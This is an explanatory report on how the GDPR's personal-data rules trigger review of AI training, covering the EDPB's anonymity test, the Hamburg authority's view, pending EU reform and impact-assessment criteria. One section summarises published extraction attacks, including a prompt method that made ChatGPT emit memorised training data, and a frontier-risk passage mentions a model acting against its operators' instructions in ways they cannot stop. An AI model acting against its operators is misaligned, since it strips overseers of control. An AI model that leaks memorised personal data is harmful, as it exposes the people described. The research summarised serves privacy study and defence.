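# Personal data as a trigger for reviewing AI training and deployment

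## How personal data came to trigger review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on information about people. EU legislators adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over information about them and gives the organisations that use such information many duties, including examining certain projects before they begin. Developers train today's AI models on enormous collections of text and images, much of it copied from the web. These collections contain a great deal of information about people, including names, photographs, complaints about landlords, wedding announcements and court judgments. As a result, the GDPR was among the first laws that European authorities used against an AI chatbot, although its drafters did not have chatbots in mind.

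### Condition, duty, examiner

A review trigger is a condition that, when met, requires someone to examine a project before or while it runs. Every trigger has three parts: the condition, the duty it sets off, and the person or body that examines the result. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, for example, the condition is a major federal action that significantly affects the environment, and the duty is to write an environmental impact statement. The agency proposing the action, such as building a dam or road, examines the statement first, though other agencies and the public can comment and opponents can sue.

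The condition that triggers a review, the duty it imposes and the choice of examiner can each fail separately. The condition can miss a dangerous project or cover thousands of harmless ones. The duty can be reduced to filling in a form that nobody reads. The examiner may be the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. Under the GDPR, a use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people triggers a duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The organisation examines its own project, and has to consult a public authority before going ahead only if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain.

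Conditions for review also differ in how close they come to the harm that people worry about. "Significantly affects the environment" comes very close, but somebody has to guess whether it applies before the review that is supposed to find out. Other conditions use a stand-in that is easier to observe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can count these operations, and the number has tended to rise with capability. Personal data is close to the harm if the worry is privacy, but it is only a stand-in for what an AI model might do in the world, and nobody chose it for that purpose.

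### The vocabulary, on one training run

Suppose a company with its European headquarters in Dublin decides to train a chatbot on text copied from public websites. Its crawler copies a forum thread in which a nurse in Lyon, writing under her full name, describes a quarrel with her employer.

The thread contains **personal data**, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The information need not be secret, sensitive or true, and it need not include a name. If a post is signed with a nickname but mentions the ward, the town and the year of a marathon, a determined reader may be able to work out who wrote it, and that can be enough to make the writer identifiable. The nurse is a **data subject**, the person whom the data are about. If the post names her supervisor, the supervisor is also a data subject, despite not having written any of it.

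**Processing** is anything that an organisation does with personal data. Copying it with a crawler, storing it on a server, removing duplicates and training a model on it all count. Deleting it also counts, so a developer that filters out the nurse's post before training has still processed it.

The company is the **controller** because it decides why and how to process the data, and it has the main legal duties. The cloud provider that rents out the chips only follows instructions, so it is a **processor** under the GDPR and has lighter duties. Someone else can also become a controller later. If a hospital downloads the finished model and trains it further on its own patients' letters, the hospital is the controller of that second round of training.

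A controller needs a **legal basis**, one of six grounds that make processing lawful: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interest. Even harmless processing is unlawful without one. The hospital could ask its patients for consent. The company in Dublin cannot realistically ask everyone who ever posted on a forum, so developers in its position usually rely on legitimate interest. This allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a lawful interest that people's rights do not override.

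If the nurse objects, she can complain to the French **regulator**, the CNIL. Each member state has at least one such data protection authority, which the GDPR calls a supervisory authority. But the company has its main EU establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the **lead regulator** and handles the cross-border case. The CNIL can comment on the draft decision and object to it. The Irish authority has unusual weight because Ireland hosts the EU headquarters of most US and Chinese AI corporations, as the Vienna privacy group noyb points out in its *AI* (2026). A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead regulator, and each national authority can pursue it separately.

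The national regulators agree on common positions through the **European Data Protection Board (EDPB)**, which also settles disputes between them. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB issued an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models.

### Older than AI

Governments were reviewing projects because of the personal data in them long before anyone trained a language model. Sweden's Data Act of 1973, the first national data protection law, required most organisations that wanted to keep a computerised register of people to get a permit from a new Data Inspection Board. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 relied mainly on notification instead. Controllers told the national authority what processing they planned, and the authority checked the kinds likely to present specific risks before they began. The GDPR later dropped general notification because, according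 to its preamble, the paperwork cost money and had not always improved protection. Instead, it required controllers to assess high-risk processing themselves.

Over about forty years, the trigger for review narrowed from any computerised register of personal data to high-risk processing, and the job of reviewing moved from the authority to the organisation under review. The change was reasonable, since requiring a permit for every database would be unworkable now that even small shops keep one. But it matters for anyone hoping to use the GDPR as a checkpoint for AI, because Europe gave up the permit system that had been a real checkpoint for personal data.

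The United States arrived at a similar condition through its rules on research with human subjects. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for forty years in order to study the disease. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and the rules on human-subjects research are now in part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). Many federal agencies share the core of these rules, known as the Common Rule.

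The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. Researchers must submit a project for review if they obtain information about living people by dealing with them directly, or if they obtain, use, study, analyse or generate "identifiable private information" about them. A researcher can meet the second condition by opening a file of medical records, without meeting anyone. An institutional review board examines the project. The board must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone from outside the institution. Unlike a controller under the GDPR, the board reviews other people's projects, and it can refuse them.

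Review then depends on whether the information is "private". Under the Common Rule, information is private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, or if it concerns behaviour in a setting where they can reasonably expect not to be recorded. The rule also exempts the secondary use of identifiable private information that is publicly available. Much research on public data therefore never gets a full review.

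The GDPR has no exemption for publicly available information. Its definition of personal data covers information whether or not it is public, and two of its provisions would make little sense otherwise. Controllers who obtain data from somewhere other than the person must tell that person whether it came from publicly accessible sources. The ban on processing sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which would be unnecessary if the law didn't cover public data.

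A doctoral student at an American university who uses a federal grant to collect a million public posts, usernames included, and train a classifier on them will probably be exempt under the Common Rule. At a Dutch university, the same student is processing personal data from the first download, and the university needs a legal basis for it, though the GDPR makes some allowances for research. This difference matters a great deal for AI because developers have mostly used public web text. Commercial training runs also fall outside the American rules for other reasons, since the Common Rule generally doesn't cover companies that spend their own money or work that aims at a product rather than generalisable knowledge.

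The Common Rule says that a review board weighing the risks of a study should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge the study produces. If a project interviewed virologists about their laboratory techniques, for example, the board would look closely at the consent forms and the storage of the recordings. On the face of it, the board would not consider what a malicious reader could do with the published results. The regulation's own example is effects on public policy, so how far the exclusion goes is open to argument. But the exclusion matters for AI risk because it means a dangerous project can trigger a review that does not consider the danger.

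### Frontier risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Frontier risks are the large-scale harms such models could cause. A model might find and exploit flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, act against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot stop, or help someone with little training produce a pathogen. These harms come from what a model can do, and they would affect people whether or not the training data included anything about them.

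A condition about personal data can flag projects that pose little danger and miss ones that are dangerous because of what a model can do. A chain of dental clinics that predicts missed appointments from patient records uses health data about thousands of people but doesn't endanger the wider public. A model trained only on viral genomes and protein structures might matter a great deal for biological security, even though its training data includes no information about living people.

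Most frontier models fall between these cases. Developers have trained large language models on much of the public web, which contains personal data, so the models meet the condition. They meet it because their training data includes people like the nurse in Lyon, regardless of whether they can write an exploit. The overlap between models that trigger review and models that are dangerous therefore depends on how developers gather their data. If developers could remove the personal data, or replace the text with synthetic text, without losing capability, fewer dangerous models would trigger review, though the models would be just as dangerous. As with the virologists, whoever carries out a review may or may not look for the danger.

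Privacy advocates sometimes connect data protection with the risks of AI. In its protest against the member states' plans for the GDPR, noyb complains that governments are loosening the rules for AI companies while leading figures at those companies warn of enormous risks from their own products. That is a fair political point, but it does not show that stricter data rules would reduce those risks.

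### The pending reform

The personal data condition for review may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists among its subjects the definition of personal data, the legal basis for training AI, and impact assessments. A related bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved much faster. It amended the AI Act and is already law, having appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to MediaLaws' *digital omnibus legislative tracker*.

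The Commission's draft needs the consent of both Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the member states sit. The two decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. The governments kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, having resisted the Commission on this point since February, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

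The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) explains that talks between the two institutions begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament had not done so by early December 2026. Its committees on industry and on civil liberties share responsibility for the bill. The internal market committee, which only gives an opinion, was scheduled to vote on its draft on 10 November, according to MediaLaws' list. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) graded more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the parts on the GDPR and online tracking.

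In October Rudl reported that Parliament's position was due in February 2027, but that date now looks less certain. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that negotiations inside Parliament have paused because of divisions within the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group. The privacy group noyb graded EPP members as having gone furthest in proposing to weaken privacy protections. That grading is a campaigner's own, but the business federation, which wants the opposite from this bill, also singles out the EPP. The outcome therefore probably depends a good deal on how the EPP resolves its divisions.

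The two sides disagree about what kind of reform this is. According to noyb, the Council's text amounts to "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for justice and consumer protection, told a congress of privacy professionals in November that simplification does not mean deregulation or weaker protections. The existing GDPR governs AI training in Europe until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect.

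## Does an AI project process personal data?

The GDPR applies to an AI project only if it involves processing personal data, so a developer has to settle this before asking whether it must do an impact assessment. The answer can differ at four stages of a project: when the developer collects data, when it trains the model, when somebody holds the finished model, and when people use it. Regulators broadly agree about collection, training and use. They disagree about the finished model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

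### Collection, training and use

Whether a project processes personal data is easiest to determine at the collection stage. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the main guidance on AI models, notes that text scraped from news outlets, social media, forums and personal websites may contain personal data. Any sizeable crawl almost certainly does. The company in Dublin started processing personal data when its crawler copied the nurse's thread.

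Training on personal data also counts as processing it. The developer runs her post through the model piece by piece and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next piece slightly better. This is a use of the post, even if the developer hopes to end up with a model that reveals nothing about anyone. Even Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA), the regulator least inclined to apply the GDPR to models, accepts this. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg DPA, requires developers who train on personal data to comply with data protection law and respect people's rights during training.

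Using the model can also involve personal data. If a ward manager pastes the nurse's CV into a chatbot and asks for a summary, both the prompt and the summary are personal data. Besides the model, a chatbot has an interface and filters, and often a search tool or database that adds text to the prompt before the model receives it, so an answer can contain facts about a person that weren't in the training data. The law covers an answer about a person even if it is wrong. The Hamburg DPA gives the example of someone who types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets false information back. That person can demand access to the data in the input and output, have them corrected and, where the conditions are met, have them erased.

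Almost every large language model project therefore processes personal data at some point. This report discusses models trained on no personal data later, along with frontier risks. Whether the model itself is personal data remains an open question.

### Why the weights matter

Suppose the Dublin company publishes its weights and a hospital in Ghent downloads them to a server. If the weights contain personal data about the nurse, the hospital is processing her data as soon as it saves the file, even before anyone prompts the model. It needs a legal basis for keeping the file, and she can ask it to erase her data from the model. That request would be hard to carry out, because her data can't be removed by simply deleting a line from the file.

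If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict how the hospital stores them. It applies once staff type in patients' details, and only to those details. Whether the weights contain personal data also affects whether a developer's unlawful training can make the hospital's use unlawful, an issue discussed in a later section.

### The EDPB's anonymity test

The Irish regulator requested the opinion on 4 September 2024, saying the national authorities had no common position. It asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, how developers can rely on legitimate interest before and after release, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The board had eight weeks from receiving a complete file, but its chair extended the deadline because the subject was complicated. The board adopted the opinion on 17 December.

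People who quote the opinion tend to forget its limits. It covers only models trained with personal data. The EDPB also leaves several parts of the GDPR unanalysed, including special category data, automated decisions and impact assessments, though it notes that they may matter. The opinion gives regulators a framework for judging individual models but doesn't rule on any specific model.

The board's answer to Ireland's opening question is that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. Some models never are, because their purpose is to reproduce information about people in the training data. The board's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic that person's voice. Most language models have no such purpose, but information about people may still be "absorbed" in their parameters, as the board puts it, and somebody may be able to extract it.

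For these models the EDPB sets a test with two conditions, and a model has to meet both to count as anonymous:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant. This includes probabilistic extraction, where the result is a good guess rather than a certain copy.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant.

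Both conditions must hold "for any data subject". If a developer trains a model on text about fifty million people and a competent attacker can recover the home addresses of three of them, the model fails the test, even if its average leak rate is low.

Regulators must consider every method of identifying someone that the developer "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. This standard comes from the GDPR's preamble. The board lists the relevant factors: the training data and training procedure, the setting in which the developer releases the model, extra information that would help identify someone, the cost and time of getting that information, and the available technology and how it is developing. Developers must also consider people who were not meant to have the model.

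This is why an internal model can count as anonymous when a public one would not. An unknown number of people can query a public model, using methods that the developer can't foresee. When only a company's staff can use a model, fewer attacks are realistic, and the board allows regulators to accept a different level of testing. The same weights could then be anonymous while only staff can use them and become personal data once the company publishes them. Because unintended disclosure also counts, a company that relies on restricted access presumably has to show that it can keep the weights secret.

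The developer carries the burden of proof. The board's list of evidence is not exhaustive, and no single item on it settles the matter. It tells regulators to look at:

- how the developer chose its sources, and which ones it excluded
- whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and how it filtered out personal data it did not need
- whether it trained in ways that discourage memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much influence on the result
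- what it did to stop the model from giving out personal data in its answers
- internal or external audits, including code reviews, that check whether it built the model as planned
- tests against known attacks, with details of who ran them, when, how, and with what results
- the paperwork, including any impact assessment or decision not to do one, the advice of the data protection officer, the ratio of training data to parameters, and what the developer told deployers about remaining risks

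This list is more demanding than it looks, because the opinion notes that measures restricting a model's answers can help against queries but may do nothing against someone who extracts data directly from the weights. It also notes that surviving a well-known attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only. If a regulator can't confirm that the developer's measures worked, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, which is itself an infringement.

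### What researchers have extracted

Experiments can help establish whether a likelihood is insignificant. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 passages with the model and ranked them by six measures designed to detect memorised text. They then selected 1,800 candidates, searched the web for each, and confirmed that 604 were memorised, with OpenAI's help in checking the training data. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

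The researchers defined a string as "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training documents. Leaks are more worrying when *k* is low, because a private phone number appears in only one or two documents, whereas a famous quotation appears in thousands. They recovered six people's usernames from a chat log that appeared in only one document. Repetition and model size also affected memorisation. In a test with web links, the full-sized model reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times in a single document, while the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, reproduced none.

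Two other findings are relevant to the EDPB's test. Carlini and colleagues recovered text that its publishers had since taken off the web, so a model might still hold the nurse's post after she deleted it. They also found a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published. Nobody had attacked the model to get that passage, and the test's words "intentionally or not" cover this kind of accident.

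*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between discoverable and extractable memorisation. Memorised text is *discoverable* if the model completes it when given the real beginning of the training passage, and *extractable* if someone without the training data can get it out. Earlier work had put discoverable memorisation at roughly 1% of the training data for many models, while known attacks had verifiably extracted only a tiny fraction of that. The researchers suspected that the attacks worked better than anyone could verify. They generated a billion tokens (word fragments) from each of nine open models and automatically compared the output with the published training sets, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised.

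ChatGPT looked much safer under the standard attack, with only 0.02% of gpt-3.5-turbo's output matching the researchers' nine-terabyte collection of web text. The researchers then found a way to make the model stop behaving like a chatbot, and it emitted training text about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages. In a sample of 15,000 outputs from the attack, 16.9% contained memorised personal details. Training the model to be an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. This is a good reason for a test to have separate conditions for queries and direct extraction.

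These figures are historical, since the attack was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo and Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. They also found that larger models, and models trained for longer, generally memorised more. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, reached a compatible result. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises it as showing that memorisation rises with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data and the amount of context in the prompt.

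Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to this picture in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They point out that a model can get an email address right without having memorised it, just as most people could guess a colleague's address from their name and employer. They therefore measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. After some tidying of formats, they divided the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer by the length of the answer. A score of 0.9 means that nine tenths of the answer was already in the prompt.

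The researchers tested three models, ranging from 560 million to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. Given the 100 preceding tokens from the training data, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap score for the correct email addresses was 0.90. When the researchers kept only prompts with a score below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses fell close to zero. The phone numbers were correct only when the prompt contained nearly the whole number, often because a fax number differing by a digit or two came just before. The researchers also asked the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone, and found very few real ones in about 328 million generated tokens. Membership inference, a method for determining whether a given text was in the training data, did little better than guessing.

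This is good evidence that earlier studies of email addresses and phone numbers overstated how much models memorise, but it doesn't show that they memorise nothing. The models tested are small by 2026 standards, and size was one of the factors that increased memorisation in earlier work. The finding also doesn't settle the EDPB's test. If a model produces the nurse's real email address, the output relates to her whether the model memorised the address or inferred it, and the EDPB expressly includes data that a model has inferred statistically, even inaccurately.

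Other recent work shows that the evidence is hard to interpret. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reproduces samples from GPT-2 XL, including a real address at the energy company Enron in the middle of garbled text about a newspaper article. Some of the other addresses in the samples were not in the training data, and a reader couldn't tell which ones were. Copyright disputes have led researchers to study longer texts, and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites work from 2026 on extracting books from commercial models. But a popular novel appears on the web many times, while the nurse's complaint on a forum in Lyon probably appears once, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it word for word. A model is more likely to have memorised the details of someone listed in the footer of every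 page of a website, and the EDPB's test covers that person too.

### The Hamburg view

Five months before the EDPB adopted its opinion, the Hamburg DPA argued that large language models store no personal data. It concluded that keeping a model on a server is not processing personal data, that people's rights of access, correction and erasure apply to an AI system's inputs and outputs but not to the model, and that a developer's breach of the law in training does not make it unlawful for others to use the model.

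The Hamburg authority's main argument is based on how models process text. Before a model receives the name "Mia Müller", software cuts it into tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and turns each one into a number. Training then records how likely the tokens are to follow one another in different contexts. For example, "Mü" often precedes "ller", but in other contexts it precedes "he" to form *Mühe*, the German word for effort. According to the authority, this is a fact about the German language, not about Ms Müller. It contrasts tokens with items that the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which, unlike "ller", each point to a particular person or thing.

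The argument is right about most of what a model learns, but it would also imply that an ordinary text file containing Ms Müller's address holds no personal data, because no single letter in the file identifies anyone. The test should be whether someone can recover the sequence, and Carlini and colleagues recovered a stranger's name, address and telephone number from GPT-2. The EDPB likewise holds that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that the connection isn't apparent. The Hamburg authority replies that encryption has a key that restores the original in full, whereas nothing restores a whole training set from a model. That is true, but recovering one record is enough to affect the person it describes.

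The Hamburg DPA's stronger argument is that extraction attacks may require both illegal means and a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour. Under the Court's case law, a person is not identifiable if identification would require either. The attacks take expertise that ordinary users lack, and deliberately defeating a developer's safeguards might be an offence under German criminal law. The authority also points out that the $200 reported in Nasr and colleagues' study covered only the queries, not the researchers' skill and time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

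That correction is fair, and it means the attack would be expensive for a curious neighbour. It is less convincing for a data broker, or for anyone once someone has published the method. Nasr and colleagues report that within a month of their discovery, several other people stumbled on the same weakness in ChatGPT without realising that the strange output was training data. The authority also says that attackers need the original training data to check what they have found. But Carlini and colleagues made their first check with ordinary web searches, and Nasr and colleagues used public collections of web text because OpenAI had never released its training data.

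GPT-2 and the open models that Nasr and colleagues tested reproduced training data without any fine-tuning, although the Hamburg paper describes reproduction mainly as something that attackers occasionally get out of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may make the problem worse. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) cites another 2026 paper reporting that fine-tuning can reactivate a model's word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. This is relevant to a hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own letters and assumes that the developer's safeguards still work.

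Hamburg's paper cites similar guidance from the Danish regulator, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report that is produced from personal data but contains only aggregates. Other German authorities lean toward the opposite view. Baden-Württemberg's regulator stated in October 2024 that someone may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal regulator, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

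The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) has proposed a position in between, which treats the prompt as the means of identification. Whether a model contains personal data then depends on how likely someone is to use a prompt that elicits the data in a given application. This fits the experiments better than a simple yes or no, and it resembles the EDPB's distinction between internal and public models. But it is hard to apply for anyone who publishes weights, because they can't know what prompts other people will use.

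The experiments support Hamburg's view that memorised personal data is rare and the EDPB's view that it exists. The second point matters more under a test that protects every data subject. A developer with a large general-purpose model trained on web text should probably assume that a regulator will treat the weights as personal data unless the developer can show otherwise. The Court of Justice had not ruled on the question when the Hamburg authority wrote, and its most relevant judgment since then concerned a bank rather than an AI model.

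### Does it depend on who holds the data?

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, dealt with the collapse of Banco Popular Español. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to link them to their authors. Several authors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled the Supervisor's decision in 2023.

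The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the concept of personal data is in substance the same as in the GDPR. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Court decided three things:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so a regulator need not analyse its content, purpose or effects to establish the link.
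- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the pseudonyms really prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the controller at the time of collection. The Single Resolution Board could identify the authors, so it had to inform them, whatever Deloitte could or could not do.

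In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, Chiara (2025) interprets the judgment as confirming that personal data is a relative concept, meaning that the same file can be personal data for one organisation but not for another.

The judgment changes little for the company in Dublin. It copied the nurse's post with her name on it, so it is in the same position as the body that collected the comments. The judgment could matter more to a developer that buys pseudonymised customer-service chats and cannot find out who the customers were. It might train on the chats without processing personal data, but free text contains many clues to identity, and a customer who mentions a rare illness and a small village may be easy to find.

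Deloitte lacked a key that somebody else held. But if a model has memorised a name along with an address, anyone who has the weights can in principle extract both without a key from the developer. Moving such a model from one company to another therefore doesn't make it anonymous in the way that moving the comments might have. The judgment does give a deployer room to argue about which means of extraction it is reasonably likely to use, and that dispute again depends on the experiments.

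### The definition in the reform

The Commission cited this judgment when it proposed rewriting the definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, sets the old and new wording side by side. Under the Commission's draft, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. The draft would also let the Commission adopt rules specifying when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain organisations.

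EDRi objects that the Commission's wording would change the test from whether a person is identifiable to whether one company can identify them, although people are now often identified by linking several companies' data. It also wants the EDPB, not the Commission, to clarify what pseudonymisation achieves. The wording could affect whether model weights count as anonymous. The EDPB's anonymity test counts the means available to "another person", but under the Commission's wording a deployer could try to argue that only its own means count, and that it has neither the skill nor the intention to attack a model.

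A Council draft dated 20 February 2026 deleted the Commission's addition to the definition, according to the IAPP's account of the leaked text. A later idea was to cover pseudonymisation in a separate article. One Council of the EU paper describes an "Article 29a", apparently an earlier version of the current text. It would move part of the GDPR's preamble on identifiability into the law itself and have the EDPB issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation.

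This has become Article 25a in the position that the Council announced in October. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a report for the German site KIberblick, explains that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that third party passes the data to someone who can, this would again count as processing personal data. A processor would always remain subject to the GDPR. Cornelißen advises teams that buy pseudonymised training data to watch this provision closely because of the rule on passing data along. A developer could train on such data freely and still fall under the GDPR when it shares the dataset with a partner that holds the customer list.

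Supporters of a bolder reform are also unhappy with the Council. In June, before the Council had settled its position, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that governments were cutting the reform back and giving power to interpret the law to the regulators whose broad readings had made the reform necessary. He has a point on pseudonymisation, where the EDPB would gain influence by explaining what the new article requires in practice. Whether that is a fault depends on one's view of the EDPB's readings.

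None of these provisions specifies whether a model's weights are personal data. But another article in the Commission's draft would require developers to protect data "residually retained" in an AI system or model. The Commission evidently assumed that a model can retain personal data after training, which the Hamburg authority denies.

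## Is an impact assessment required?

Article 35(1) of the GDPR requires an impact assessment only if processing personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Nearly every AI project that trains on web text processes personal data, but that alone does not make an assessment mandatory. A bakery that takes names and phone numbers for cake orders also processes personal data, and it does not need one. The controller has to judge the risk from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, with particular attention to new technologies. A regulator can fine a controller that skips a required assessment up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

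The *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) explain this threshold. They were issued by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the EDPB. The guidelines describe a risk as an event and its consequences, which the controller estimates by likelihood and severity. The rights at stake are mainly privacy and data protection, but they can include freedom of speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination. A developer therefore has to consider risks other than leaks, such as a chatbot writing weaker job references for people with foreign names.

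### Three cases that always count

Article 35(3) names three kinds of processing that always need an assessment:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale processing of special category data, or of data about criminal convictions and offences
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area

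Training a language model doesn't fit any of these cases neatly. The company in Dublin makes no decision about the nurse when it trains on her post. Its crawler works through public forums systematically, but the Working Party's examples of publicly accessible areas are all physical places, such as a piazza, a train station or a public library. The case about special category data comes closest, because a large crawl picks up posts about illness, religion and party politics from many people. The provision doesn't make the controller's intention a condition, so it would be a weak defence for the company to say that it isn't looking for such data, unlike a hospital that keeps medical records on purpose.

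The list is also open-ended, so processing outside the three cases can still need an assessment. Most of the argument about AI concerns such processing.

### The nine criteria

The Article 29 Working Party drew up nine criteria to help controllers judge whether processing is likely to result in a high risk. As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two of them needs an assessment, and each further criterion makes high risk more likely. Planned safeguards do not reduce the number of criteria met, but should be considered in the assessment itself.

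The examples in the guidelines show that this rule is rough. A company that monitors its employees' workstations and internet use meets two criteria, systematic monitoring and vulnerable people (employees can't easily refuse), and probably needs an assessment. A single doctor's patient files also meet two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the doctor probably doesn't need an assessment because the GDPR's preamble makes an allowance for individual practitioners. An online magazine that emails the same daily digest to all its subscribers meets only the large-scale criterion and can skip the assessment, though in other cases one criterion can be enough to require it.

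The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), which the board adopted for public consultation in March, still lists these criteria as tick-boxes. Controllers can also tick boxes for an obligation under national law, a recommendation from their data protection officer, a change in the risks of existing processing, or one of the three statutory cases, but there is no box for AI.

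### Scoring two projects

Suppose the Dublin company trains its chatbot on scraped web text. A few months later, it trains the finished model further on two million mathematics problems that a program generated and can check. The problems mention people, such as a Priya who shares out twelve apples, but these people are fictional.

The maths run adds no personal data. If the Hamburg authority is right that model weights contain no personal data, the run doesn't process any, and there is no need to count criteria. The last column of the table is based on the opposite assumption, that the model has memorised some personal data and that adjusting its weights processes those data again.

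| Criterion | Training on web text | Further training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | No | No |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No | No |
| Systematic monitoring | Arguable | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes | Arguable |
| Large scale | Yes | Arguable |
| Matching or combining datasets | Arguable | No |
| Vulnerable people | Arguable | Arguable |
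| Innovative use of technology | Arguable | Arguable |
| Preventing people from exercising a right or using a service or contract | Arguable | No |

The web-text model meets two criteria if the assessor settles every arguable point in the company's favour, and seven if the assessor is strict. The maths run meets between zero and four.

The company can hardly dispute that its crawl is large-scale, because a general web crawl involves millions of people. The GDPR doesn't define the term, but the guidelines list the factors to consider: the number of people, the volume and range of data, the duration and the geographical extent. According to the CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024), a large training set does not automatically mean large-scale processing, because the number of people in it matters.

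The criterion on sensitive data covers special category data as well as financial details, location data, private emails and diaries. The fact that data is already public can be a factor if people could expect the later use. The nurse presumably expected other nurses to read her post, but didn't expect a company to train a chatbot on it.

Reasonable assessors could differ on the other points:

- Monitoring means observing or controlling people, including through data collected over networks. The guidelines worry that people may not know who is collecting their data and can't avoid it, and both are true of crawling. But the company wants the nurse's sentences and has no interest in watching her. A crawler that returns to the same forum every week looks more like monitoring than a single download does.
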